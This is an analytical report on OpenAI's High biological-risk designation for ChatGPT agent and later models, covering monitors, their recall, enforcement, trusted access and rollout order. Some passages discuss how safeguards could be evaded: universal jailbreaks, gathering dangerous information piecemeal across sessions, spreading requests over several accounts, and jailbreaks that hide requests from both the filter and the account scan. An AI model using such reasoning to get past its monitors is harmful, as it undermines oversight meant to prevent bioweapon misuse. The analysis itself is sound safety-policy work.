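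With a given filter, OpenAI can usually catch more harmful content only by blocking more legitimate content, though a better filter can ease that trade-off. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 after its release and found that the share of benign and near-boundary biology questions the model answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% in a week, while it still refused about 99% of hazardous ones. SecureBio attributed the change to the filters around the model. The over-blocking on ChatGPT agent therefore partly reflected the quality of OpenAI's filters in July 2025, and the launch figures may not describe how the product behaved a few months later.

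### The risks OpenAI accepted

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after launch. It considered this risk small enough because such a jailbreak would be hard to find, users who sought dangerous content might lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to learn of publicly discovered attacks and fix them. It also listed several narrower risks, some of which result from how the filters work.

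Experts disagree about where some dual-use biology becomes dangerous, so OpenAI's policy might allow content that a specialist would restrict. OpenAI accepted this risk because it considered its policy conservative, more likely to refuse a benign question than to answer a dangerous one. Its safety argument therefore relied partly on over-blocking, and much of the burden fell on legitimate researchers.

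A user might also gather dangerous information in small pieces, by asking for gradually more detail or by combining harmless answers from separate sessions. The reasoning monitor is poorly suited to catching this because it classifies responses individually, and each one may be acceptable. OpenAI considered the risk low because people without a biology background had shown no large improvement on one-hour quizzes when they could use the agent. That is weak evidence about attackers who, in OpenAI's threat model, would persist for weeks or months, and even weaker evidence about the experts whom the threat model also covers.

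Once trusted access began, it would add another risk, because safety would depend partly on how well the approved institutions controlled their use of a less restricted agent. OpenAI expected its vetting and access conditions to keep this risk minimal.

The remaining risk came from letting users watch the agent work. Forbidden material could appear briefly in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in the on-screen record of its actions, even if the system later blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought such fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. It left this risk out of a similar list of remaining risks that it published for GPT-5 in August.

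## How much of that protection existed before the designation?

Much of the protection existed before the designation. OpenAI put a biological monitor on o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and in June it reported monitors on all its products that used frontier models, though it had rated none of those models High. The July designation's own effect is hard to isolate, partly because OpenAI built the earlier safeguards while expecting a High model.

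### The monitor on o3

The Preparedness Framework did not require a Safeguards Report for o3 or o4-mini, because OpenAI had placed both below High. In the models' system card, OpenAI (2025) nevertheless described "significant mitigations". The main one in biology was a new reasoning monitor that could block a model's response. OpenAI already used a similar monitor on its image generator.

OpenAI tested the monitor on conversations from a red-teaming campaign, in which people had spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological help from the models. The red-teamers flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. In a simulation, the monitor blocked all but four of these, a recall of 98.7%. Because this was a simulation, nobody could respond to a block by trying a different approach, as a real attacker would. OpenAI acknowledged this gap and relied on human monitoring to cover it. OpenAI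 gave no precision figure, so the result does not show how many harmless conversations the monitor would have blocked.

The April monitor's 98.7% can't be compared with the 83.8% recall of the agent's monitor in July because the two tests are too different. The July test was built partly from the failures of the monitor's predecessor, so the newer monitor could be better and still score lower. Running the April monitor on the July test would have allowed a direct comparison, but OpenAI published no such result.

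OpenAI also filtered hazardous material out of the two models' training data and trained them to refuse high-risk biological requests. It was developing better classifiers to find accounts that made such requests. So by April, o3 had early forms of the trained refusals, automatic blocking and human follow-up that OpenAI later described for the agent.

### From the June plan to the July system card

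In June, OpenAI presented these measures as parts of a single plan, which its board's safety committee had reviewed. OpenAI had used releases such as o3 to improve the technical systems and "work out the kinks" in human review, so o3 served partly as practice for the first High launch. In July, OpenAI wrote that the agent's safeguards built on more than a year of work and included the measures it had described in June.

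| Safeguard | June 2025 plan | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Developed with outside experts | Reviewed by a wider group of experts | Extended |
| Model training | Refuse harmful requests; give only general answers on dual-use topics | Much the same rules, with a written taxonomy | Mostly more detail |
| Monitoring | On all product surfaces with frontier models | Two stages, covering all agent traffic | Extended to a new product, with more detail |
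| Human review | People review suspicious activity when needed | Biothreat experts take part; measures against repeat offenders | Mostly more detail |
| Red teaming | Experts already attacking the whole system | Tests on the agent itself, with published results | Extended |
| Security | Several layers of protection against theft of the model | Almost the same description | No visible change |
| Repairs after launch | No dedicated programme described | Rapid remediation team and bug bounty | New in the public account |
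| Safeguards Report | Not required for o3 | Completed and reviewed | New |

The monitoring row is the most important for judging what the designation caused. Taken literally, the June statement means that the agent would have had biological monitors even if the Safety Advisory Group had placed it below High, because it was a frontier model in an OpenAI product. OpenAI first described the two-stage design and the scanning of tool calls in July, but either could be older. OpenAI said in its June post that it was withholding details that might help attackers, so it may have already had these features and left them out.

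The training rules also changed little, but the agent followed them more reliably than o3 did, so the fuller description probably reflects some real improvement in training.

The UK's AI Security Institute had also begun red teaming the biological safeguards in May, before the designation, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The first rounds used o3 and an older version of the safeguards. OpenAI described the red teaming as ongoing work on the safeguards for both the agent and GPT-5.

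There is no public evidence that the designation changed OpenAI's security, even though the framework sets a security standard for High models. OpenAI's July account of how it protects its models from theft repeats the June one almost word for word. The company may already have met the standard, or it may have made changes that it preferred not to describe. In a review titled *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch pointed out that OpenAI never explicitly claimed to have met the High security standard, and added that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

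### The problem of anticipation

The framework calls for OpenAI to start work on safeguards before any formal finding if a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and the company's statements suggest that it started early. In April it wrote that it was investing more in safeguards "in preparation" for a High model. In July it wrote that it had expanded its work with biosecurity experts in anticipation of reaching High.

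A company that expects a designation can therefore change its products before the designation is made. OpenAI added some of o3's protections because it expected a High model to follow, so comparing o3 with the agent understates the designation's effect.

Comparing the agent with o3 could miss much of the effect of OpenAI's safety training. On the expert red-team prompts, the agent's rate of safe responses was five percentage points higher than o3's. If preparing for a High model had already raised o3's rate by ten points, the full effect would be 15 points, and the comparison would capture only a third of it. The ten points are hypothetical, because OpenAI has not published what o3 would have scored without that preparation. The five-point gap may also be too small because o3 may have improved between April and the test. OpenAI published o3's score in August, and it tests the latest version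 of models already in use.

Some biological protection would probably have existed even without a High threshold, though. In April OpenAI was also monitoring for serious cybersecurity threats, although it had not described its models as being on the cusp of High in that area. It already prohibited people from using its products to cause harm, and it had a similar monitor on its image generator.

The answer depends largely on whether "the designation" means the framework's rule for High models or the July decision to apply that rule to this launch. The rule was influencing OpenAI by April at the latest, so a before-and-after comparison understates the rule's effect. The same comparison could overstate the effect of the July decision, because some of the improvements made between April and July would have happened anyway. If the Safety Advisory Group had placed the agent below High, OpenAI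 probably would not have removed monitors it was already running on o3.

### From extra protection to a condition of release

The clearest change in July was in OpenAI's argument for why the product was safe to release. In the April framework, OpenAI wrote that it had until then been confident in releasing its models because its evaluations showed that even the most advanced were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, with or without safeguards. The monitor on o3 was an additional protection, so OpenAI's stated reason for considering o3 safe would have held even if the monitor had failed completely.

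OpenAI could not make the same argument for the agent. By treating it as High, OpenAI accepted for the launch decision that the agent might help a novice make a biological weapon, so the case for release depended on the safeguards working. AI Lab Watch said the safeguards were now "load-bearing" for the first time.

OpenAI's staff described the shift similarly. In posts reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, called the launch a pivotal moment. Gu wrote that before a model reached High, preparedness work had meant analysing capabilities and planning safeguards. For the agent and more capable models after it, the safeguards had "become an operational requirement". Boaz Barak's comment that releasing the agent without the safeguards would have been irresponsible also implies that the release depended on them.

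This affects what OpenAI may do with a safeguard after launch. The framework would have allowed OpenAI to switch off o3's biological monitor, because it requires no such protection below High. If OpenAI switched off the agent's monitor, it would need another way to keep the risk low enough. It must also review whether the agent's safeguards are still sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. A major new feature can require another review if the existing Safeguards Report no longer fits the product.

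The change was less sharp than Gu's account suggests, because it is doubtful that o3 was safe without safeguards. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists within their own specialities on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Lab Watch argued that OpenAI had never explained why it thought such a model gave novices no meaningful help.

OpenAI also seems to have relied on the safeguards publicly before it did so formally. In April, TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* quoted an email in which the company pointed to the protections on o3 and o4-mini, including the thousand hours of red teaming and the 98.7% result. Its formal position at the time was that the models were not capable enough to need them. Barak did not say that the danger began with the agent. Nolan reported that he thought the claim that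 models only provide what a search could find might have been true in 2024 but was "definitely not true today". If the danger grew gradually over that period, o3's supposedly optional safeguards may already have been necessary.

### The carry-over to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after the agent, and treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High for biology. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes many of the biological safeguards as parallel to the agent's and refers to the agent's card for details of the threat model, the taxonomy and the process for fixing flaws. OpenAI trained the reasoning model to follow the same two rules on weaponization and dual-use biology. It also reused the agent's classifier and reasoning monitor, and reprinted their July test results without retesting them.

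The framework allows this kind of reuse, but reuse assumes that the monitors would detect dangerous material from GPT-5 as well as they had from the agent. Attacks on the complete system tested this assumption indirectly. Red teamers on Gray Swan, a platform for testing AI models, made 28,367 attempts to get answers to questions about biological weapons and submitted 277 high-quality reports of jailbreaks. The system blocked the red teamers on average once every four messages, so the monitors were at least active on GPT-5.

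OpenAI did introduce "safe completions", a training method that judges whether the model's answer is safe instead of using the user's apparent intent to decide whether to refuse. GPT-5's reasoning model was also the first High model that OpenAI offered to outside developers through its API. A developer may have thousands of users whom OpenAI cannot tell apart, so the company added a way for developers to distinguish them. In some cases, OpenAI could also hold back an answer until the monitor had checked it.

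GPT-5 received the same biological safeguards as ChatGPT agent, although it was a general-purpose model and not a product built around a remote browser and a terminal. The safeguards were evidently not specific to agents, which helps to separate the effect of the High rating from that of the agent's design. Their reuse so soon afterwards is weaker evidence that the rating was the reason for them, because OpenAI already had a finished system and had been preparing it for both launches since May. The Safeguards Report is better evidence of the rating's effect. OpenAI did not have to produce one for o3, but it produced one for the agent and another for GPT-5.

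OpenAI's description of coverage supports the same conclusion. OpenAI promised that the two-stage system would check all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning model and a smaller version of it. In that passage, it did not promise this for the fast model, which answered most ChatGPT questions and which OpenAI had not announced as High. The fast model may still have had biological monitoring, given what OpenAI wrote in June about all its frontier products, but OpenAI did not present that monitoring as part of the case for releasing the model.

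## What changed for individual accounts?

Unlike a filter, which acts on a message, account-level enforcement acts on the person who sent it, through a warning, suspension or ban. OpenAI described two kinds of enforcement for ChatGPT agent users in different parts of the system card. The first enforced its usage policies, which apply to all OpenAI services and would have applied to the agent whatever its rating. OpenAI listed the second, a system for finding and banning people who wanted the agent's help with biological weapons, among the safeguards for a High launch.

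The High designation led OpenAI to rely more on existing penalties for individual accounts. In June, it had warned that biological misuse could lead to a suspended account, further investigation and, in egregious cases, a report to the police. In July, OpenAI argued that if the model gave dangerous help and the filters failed to block it, enforcement would catch the user before the misuse led to severe harm. OpenAI had not needed that argument to justify releasing o3.

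### Ordinary enforcement and the biological system

OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations of its usage policies. It forbids users from bypassing protective measures such as rate limits and safety filters, so a successful jailbreak breaks the rules regardless of its topic.

OpenAI's 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, describes how an ordinary case proceeds. An automated system records each account's violations and warns the user that OpenAI may close the account. Human reviewers usually check the individual violations that could lead to closure. OpenAI closes accounts for egregious violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, and for repeatedly breaking other rules. According to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account*, a warning does not suspend the account, but further violations can lead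 to permanent deactivation.

For biology, OpenAI scans conversations with the agent and uses the filters' taxonomy to choose accounts for review by people, including biothreat experts. It bans users it finds trying to create a biological threat, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. It did not mention a warning stage, so a first serious offence may lead directly to a ban.

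OpenAI left it unclear how far a legitimate researcher could go before risking a ban. The system card's main description of biological enforcement directs bans at people "attempting to leverage ChatGPT Agent to create a biological threat". Elsewhere, it mentions banning users who request biorisk content. That broader wording doesn't depend on intent, so it could cover a vaccine researcher who wants a detailed protocol. Human reviewers presumably settle such cases, though they may have little evidence beyond the conversation.

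The system card also has no separate enforcement rule for Enterprise or Education workspaces, where an employer or university manages the accounts. The filters cover all agent traffic, so these users would have been monitored too. But OpenAI did not explain whether it would ban only the user who broke the rules or act against the whole organization.

### Why a pattern can reveal more than one answer

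A filter checks each exchange separately, but even a weak system for detecting suspicious accounts could catch a persistent user over the weeks or months that OpenAI expected an attacker to need. OpenAI published no detection rate, so take a hypothetical 5% chance that each dangerous exchange leads to a ban. The user would have a 95% chance of still having the account after one such exchange, but if the chances are independent, only about a 5% chance (0.95^60) after 60.

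The user could instead spread the 60 exchanges evenly over ten accounts. Each account would then have about a 26% chance of a ban, so the user would lose two or three accounts on average. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on linking accounts that belong to the same person. OpenAI listed multiple accounts, account takeovers and returning banned users among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. It did not publish how it links accounts or how often it succeeds.

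Enforcement also has to catch misuse that the filters miss. OpenAI uses the same taxonomy for the filters and the account scan, so a jailbreak that hides a request from one may hide it from the other. Most attackers would fail at least once before finding such a jailbreak, which would leave a record of blocked requests, but someone who got a working jailbreak from another person would leave no such record.

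### The two-day test

OpenAI tested its enforcement process on two days of traffic from red teamers. All the red teamers active in those two days ended up in a queue for high-risk cases. Staff reviewed their accounts by hand and banned them.

The test showed that suspicious accounts could reach human reviewers, who would act on them. It could not measure how often OpenAI would ban innocent users, because every account belonged to someone whose job was to attack the safeguards.

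The test is also weak evidence about how many dangerous users OpenAI would detect. OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts involved. If they belonged to the 16 specialists in its expert red-teaming campaign, catching all 16 would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a system that misses about one such user in six. Red teamers may also be unusually easy to spot because they make many attempts in a short time. A patient attacker might ask one careful question a day among hundreds of ordinary ones. OpenAI did not report how long the reviews took or whether the reviewers knew the accounts belonged to testers.

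### Bans and errors since the launch

OpenAI's main public figures on enforcement do not include how many people it has banned over biology, or how many of those bans were mistakes. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, but no comparable figure for biology. This may be partly because US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they discover, while The Decoder noted that OpenAI has no such duty to report users who ask about biological weapons.

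The company's European reports are a poor substitute. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the figures cover only users in the EU, classify warnings as suspensions, and count each action separately when OpenAI takes several over the same content. Because of the last two practices, a total from these reports would overstate how many people had lost their accounts.

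The closest thing to a count comes from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most requests concerned poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Experts in biology and terrorism later judged some answers accurate enough to be deadly. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. Neither Pearl nor The Decoder linked these cases to ChatGPT agent specifically.

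OpenAI found these users, but some had already received their instructions. A ban at that point might still come in time to stop a biological weapon, but a single accurate answer might be enough to make a poison. Account bans are therefore less reassuring for most of the cases the newspaper described than for the biological threats OpenAI designed its enforcement around.

Even a very low error rate could produce many wrongful bans. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the company wrongly banned one in 100,000 of them, about 9,000 people would lose their accounts, many times the number it reportedly caught. That error rate is hypothetical, and OpenAI uses human review partly to avoid such mistakes.

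Some users say that OpenAI has deactivated their accounts by mistake. In *My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported losing an account after asking GPT-5.5 Pro, a later model, a biology question, and then losing the appeal. In another thread, *Account Suspension Appeal*, a student wrote that OpenAI had restored many accounts after admitting that it had deactivated them by mistake, but not the student's. That incident had no apparent connection to biology. Neither complaint includes OpenAI's side, so they are little evidence of how often it makes such mistakes.

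Users can appeal a warning through a link in the notification email or an online form, according to OpenAI's help site. The company also generally allows appeals against account closures, and a person reviews them. Users in the EU can challenge certain decisions through a formal complaints procedure, and the Digital Services Act also lets them seek to settle disputes out of court. None of these routes is specific to biology, and OpenAI has not said whether a biothreat expert would review a scientist's appeal.

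OpenAI largely decides whether a case goes to the police. It told the Wall Street Journal that it refers users it considers a credible real-world danger. Its December 2025 law enforcement policy (OpenAI, 2025) allows it to disclose user data if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury in an emergency. In a letter about AI chatbots, US representatives Foushee and Thompson described a case outside biology. They wrote that OpenAI had declined to give the police flagged conversations about gun violence with a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

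### Trusted access

As well as removing users for what they asked, OpenAI planned to let vetted customers ask for more. It announced in the agent's system card that it was building a trusted access programme for work in areas such as biodefence and the life sciences. Approved customers would get a less restricted agent that answered dual-use questions in detail but still withheld help with weaponization. Before approving customers, OpenAI would consider their biosafety and security controls and how they intended to use the agent. The plan sounded more cautious than the one in June, when OpenAI had spoken of giving vetted institutions "maximally helpful" models.

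On its help site, OpenAI called this the Life Science Research Special Access Program and limited it to select institutions that had service agreements with the company. They could request an application from their account representative. In July 2026, OpenAI still said there that it was building the programme. It does not appear to have named any institution that received a less restricted version of ChatGPT agent.

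By then OpenAI had put the idea into practice with a different product. On 16 April 2026, nine months after the agent's launch, it released GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology and drug discovery, to qualified Enterprise customers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), customers had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that researchers were warning that AI models trained on biological data could help people design dangerous pathogens.

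GPT-Rosalind is a specialized scientific model, not the less restricted agent that OpenAI had promised. Its limited release fits OpenAI's stated aim of preventing biological misuse, but starting with large companies would also make commercial sense for an expensive business product. The limited release is therefore weaker evidence of the High designation's effect than the programme OpenAI announced in July 2025 specifically as a way around the agent's limits on dual-use answers.

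OpenAI soon widened access. In May 2026 it launched a scheme to sponsor developers of biodefence tools, open to qualified applicants worldwide. It also gave access to selected US government and allied partners and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which supports vaccine development, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. In its biodefence plan the following month, OpenAI combined this wider access with monitoring and kept the power to narrow or revoke it. The plan's approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. In September, OpenAI ended the research preview and made GPT-Rosalind available to eligible organizations worldwide.

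Access still depends on belonging to an approved organization. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the organization's approval determines which workspaces can use the model. Laboratories at US universities can apply through an academic plan, which is separate from an ordinary Education subscription and has its own checks. Neither route covers scientists who pay for their own accounts. One of them suggested in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* that OpenAI verify researchers individually through a work email address or an institutional identity card. This would confirm who the researcher was, but it would not give OpenAI an institution to supervise their use of the model. Without an approved institution, a virologist who pays for their own account gets the same restricted answers as the general public and risks the same ban for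 pressing for more.

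## Did the designation decide who got the agent first, and where?

The designation probably did not decide who got ChatGPT agent first, or where. Trusted access would have sorted customers by institution and purpose of work, but OpenAI released the agent to everyone outside it according to what they paid and where they lived. OpenAI did not present either limit as a biological safeguard. Subscribers on the $20 plan waited up to a week, which OpenAI blamed on heavy demand. Subscribers in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland also waited about a week, and OpenAI gave no reason. Its earlier agents, which it had not designated High, had reached most of these subscribers more slowly or not at all.

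### The order of subscribers

In July 2025, individuals could use ChatGPT for free or pay $20 a month for Plus or $200 a month for Pro. Organizations could buy Team, Enterprise or Education plans. On 17 July, OpenAI said Pro users would get the agent by the end of the day, Plus and Team users over the next few days, and Enterprise and Education users in the coming weeks.

OpenAI kept the first promise, at least outside Europe, but delayed the second. According to BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* (2025), OpenAI postponed access for Plus and Team users to Monday 21 July because of "higher-than-expected demand". On 24 July it apologized for the delay and announced that all Plus, Pro and Team users had the agent, in a post reproduced in BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* (2025). Enterprise and Education users got access on 8 August, 22 days after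 launch, according to OpenAI's release notes for *ChatGPT Agent*. Those notes list Plus and Team under 17 July, which was only the date of the announcement.

Demand is a believable reason for the postponement. The agent ran on its own virtual computer, and a single task could take a long time. BGR's reviewer asked it to find a half-marathon and a marathon in Europe within two weeks of each other, with travel between them, and waited 23 minutes for the report. OpenAI had already given the agent to its Pro users by then, and nothing it published points to a biological problem that week, although a company might prefer to blame popularity for a delay that had another cause.

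OpenAI had already planned to serve Pro users first when it learned how popular the agent was, so demand does not explain that plan. OpenAI gave no reason for the order. The most likely explanation is commercial. People who pay ten times as much expect to get new products early, and starting with a smaller group puts less strain on the computers. OpenAI has rationed other products this way. In August 2025 it wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that only Pro users could have GPT-4.5, an older model, "due to GPUs", the chips that run AI models. GPT-4.5 came out before OpenAI had designated anything High.

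The wait for Enterprise and Education was also routine. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025, Plus, Pro and Team users got it that day, while Enterprise and Education users had to wait some weeks. In June, Pro and Team users got o3-pro a week before Enterprise and Education did. With the agent, there was also a practical reason for a gap. OpenAI's help page for *ChatGPT Agent* describes controls for workspace administrators, who could choose which employees had the agent and which apps it could reach, and could ask OpenAI to block particular websites. The agent was off in Enterprise workspaces until an administrator turned it on.

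### Message limits, free users and developers

Pro users could send the agent 400 messages a month, and other paying users 40. The request that started a task counted toward the limit, as did each run of a scheduled task, but later steps such as answering the agent's questions or logging in to a website did not. Users could buy more messages with credits.

OpenAI sold extra messages, which is a good reason to doubt that the limits had a biological purpose. Letting an attacker pay to go faster would have made little sense if the limits were meant to slow attackers down. The highest allowance also went to anyone who paid $200 a month, without any check on what they wanted it for. Ten Plus accounts would have cost the same and provided the same 400 messages. According to the help page, OpenAI set some further limits, such as a cap on how many tasks a user could run at once, so that the product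 would work well for everyone.

The allowances may still have hindered some misuse. A Plus user who needed 60 separate tasks would have run out in the first month and had to wait, buy credits or open another account. But the number of messages only loosely measures how much help a person gets, because one message could start lengthy research across many websites.

OpenAI appears never to have offered the agent to free users or outside developers. According to the help page, the agent was available only on paid plans and only through ChatGPT's own website and apps. The page now adds that the agent is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, a newer agent. The system card states that, at launch, the agent did not accept custom developer messages, which are the standing instructions that outside companies add when they build on an OpenAI model.

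The lack of a developer version is the limit on access that is easiest to connect with biology, because OpenAI relied on bans and could not easily tell a developer's customers apart. In January it had announced plans to offer the model behind Operator to developers soon, but the agent's launch post contained no such plan. Three weeks after the agent's launch, OpenAI released GPT-5 to developers despite that model's High designation. The designation might have made a developer version of the agent harder to release in July, but it was not a lasting obstacle. It's also possible that OpenAI simply wanted the agent to attract subscribers to ChatGPT.

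### Why Europe waited

At launch, OpenAI wrote only that it was still working on access for the EEA and Switzerland. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Agent Access Globally* (2025), a Blockchain.News summary of an OpenAI post, reported that Pro users there now had full access and that OpenAI had begun releasing the agent to Plus users worldwide. The article's timestamp, the best available date for the end of the wait, is early on 23 July, which may still have been 22 July in California. The wait therefore lasted five or six days.

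Blockchain.News is a weak source because it covers cryptocurrencies and used the announcement mainly to speculate about the prices of AI-related tokens. But its date fits the other evidence. BGR's reviewer, a Plus subscriber in Europe, had already tried the agent when reporting OpenAI's announcement of 24 July. European Pro users therefore probably got the agent slightly before many American Plus users did.

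Neither report includes a reason from OpenAI for the wait. In February, when Operator was late to arrive in the European Union, BGR had written that OpenAI needed more time there because the EU regulates technology more tightly. That was BGR's own interpretation, but OpenAI's other releases make it plausible.

The EEA countries and Switzerland had to wait for the agent, and they had also waited longest for Operator, whose browser the agent had taken over. Engadget's *ChatGPT's AI agent Operator is now available for most Pro users* (2025) includes a 21 February post in which OpenAI wrote that it was still working on Operator for the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Liechtenstein and Iceland. The United Kingdom got Operator that day and was not among the exceptions to the agent's launch. OpenAI had rated Operator Low for biological risk, so biology is a poor explanation for a list that the company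 apparently reused in July.

OpenAI also withheld much simpler features from Europe that year. On 24 July, the day it finished releasing the agent to individual subscribers, it gave Pro users outside the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom connections to Canva, a design service with no apparent biological risk, and Notion, a note-taking app. In May, it had let Team customers everywhere connect deep research to their Dropbox files, but excluded Plus and Pro users in the same European countries. This difference between business and personal accounts within one country suggests that the rules on personal data mattered more than any danger in the tool. The delays could also be short. OpenAI connected deep research to GitHub, a site for storing code, on 8 May, and included European Plus and Pro users a week later.

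The regional limits would also make little sense as a biological safeguard, because they kept the agent from people in Norway while offering it to people in Britain and most other countries where ChatGPT operates. OpenAI's threat model covers an attacker's motives, resources and abilities, with no indication that Europeans pose a greater risk than anyone else.

### Operator and deep research

OpenAI had been more cautious with Operator. It released Operator on 23 January 2025 only to Pro users in the United States, "to ensure a safe and iterative rollout" (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). It planned to add Plus, Team and Enterprise users once it was confident that Operator was safe and usable at scale.

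Operator reached Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and several other countries on 21 February, 29 days after its American release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). It reached the EEA and Switzerland on 13 March, 49 days after the American release. That rollout was again limited to Pro users, according to OpenAI's announcement, which appears in LatestLY's *OpenAI Operator AI Agent Rolled Out in More Countries to Pro Users* (2025). Operator had still not reached the cheaper plans when ChatGPT agent replaced it in July.

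Deep research also began with Pro users but spread faster. OpenAI extended it to Plus, Team, Enterprise and Education users in February, the month it was released. The extension included users in Europe, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Deep Research Rolls Out To More Premium Plans*. The Decoder wrote on 21 February that deep research had only recently become available in the EU, so European Pro users had got it slightly earlier. OpenAI also limited its use, giving Pro users 100 queries a month at first and 120 later.

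OpenAI had not designated deep research or Operator High, yet it released both in stages, limited how much people could use deep research, and made Europe wait. It also cited safety more explicitly when staging Operator's release than when staging the agent's. The agent reached Plus and Team users within a week, and all paid plans in about the time deep research had taken. If the High designation had been the main reason for restricting access, the agent should have been the slowest of the three.

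The comparison cannot prove that the designation had no effect. Operator was an early preview of a new kind of product. By July, OpenAI had six months' experience of running a browser for its customers, and had presumably dealt with whatever held Operator up in Europe. This would have made the agent easier to release widely, and without the designation it might have gone out even faster. But even if the designation caused the whole wait for Plus users and for Europe, it delayed their access by about a week.

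### Later launches

GPT-5 is a better comparison because OpenAI released it three weeks after the agent, with the same biological filters and a High designation for its reasoning model. Yet OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes for 7 August describe a gradual release to Free, Plus, Pro and Team users worldwide, with Enterprise and Education to follow soon.

Only paying users could select the reasoning model. Everyone else used a system that switched automatically between a fast model and the reasoning model, depending partly on how hard the question was. Free users could therefore presumably reach the model that OpenAI treated as High, but had less control over when.

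This makes it unlikely that OpenAI kept the agent from free users on biological grounds. If it had, it would have had to consider its filters good enough only for paying customers in July, then good enough for everyone in August after almost no change. The agent's cost is a simpler explanation, since GPT-5 could answer most questions without occupying a virtual computer for 20 minutes.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduced a new default model for free users and users of Go, a low-cost plan. OpenAI treated both models in the update as High in biology and cybersecurity. Each exceeded the score that OpenAI considers a warning sign on three of the four biology tests for the High threshold. OpenAI had called its evidence about ChatGPT agent less than definitive and had charged at least $20 a month for it. By August 2026 it was giving away models with test results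 it found more worrying, though its safeguards had also had another year to improve.

OpenAI's newer agents still start with the more expensive plans. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 to Pro, Enterprise and Education users first, with Plus and Business to follow within days, and left out the Free and Go plans. According to a later edition of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes, it was available in every region where OpenAI operates. By August, ChatGPT Work was running on versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI also treated as High. Evidently, OpenAI could release an agent built on High models in Europe on its first day.

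| Launch | High in biology? | First users | Other plans | EEA and Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, 23 January 2025 | No | Pro, in the US only | Never | 13 March |
| Deep research, February 2025 | No | Pro | Other paid plans by the end of February | By 21 February |
| ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Yes | Pro | Plus and Team by 24 July; Enterprise and Education on 8 August | About 22 July |
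| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Yes, for the reasoning model | Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Enterprise and Education soon afterwards | From the start |
| ChatGPT Work, 9 July 2026 | On High models by August | Pro, Enterprise and Education | Plus and Business within days; not Free or Go | From the start |

OpenAI has continued to withhold particular features from Europe. In May 2026, its coding agent, Codex, became able to click and type in Windows programs, but not in the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A tool released in June, which learns a task by watching the user do it once, was also unavailable in those places, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes. In August, OpenAI introduced Computer History, which records what people do in selected apps on their Macs. It reached business users in Europe after a week, roughly as long as ChatGPT agent had taken.

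In another case, OpenAI restricted a feature in Europe but not the model behind it. On 29 September 2026 it launched "dots", always-on agents that have their own cloud computers and run on a model called GPT-6 Astra. It did not offer them to Pro users in the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Eight days later it began a worldwide release of GPT-6 in ordinary chats, where the Pro reasoning option used the same model. If GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of biology had been the problem, OpenAI would have had to keep it out of European chats too. The restriction applied to an agent that works unsupervised with people's accounts and data, which also fairly describes what was new about ChatGPT agent.

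### The safety claim OpenAI did not make

OpenAI could have argued that the rollout reduced the biological risk. The Preparedness Framework allows such an argument under trust-based access. OpenAI's examples of supporting measures include gradual release and different rate limits for different people, and the agent's rollout had both.

The system card does not argue that the designation decided who got the agent first, or where. Its "access control" claim is about theft of the model, and the security measures behind that claim do not affect which customers could use the agent.

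Secrecy can't explain the omission from the card, since OpenAI had publicly announced the message limits and the order in which subscribers would get the agent. The card did mention a bug bounty and a trusted access programme that did not exist yet.

OpenAI linked the safety risk of the agent's broader audience to live websites and private data, and it responded by adding safeguards rather than limiting the number of users.

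The rollout order was also nearly the opposite of one based on trust. Individuals who could pay $200 got the agent first, while Enterprise and Education customers got it last, even though they have contracts with OpenAI and administrators who can supervise their users. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind to vetted companies first.

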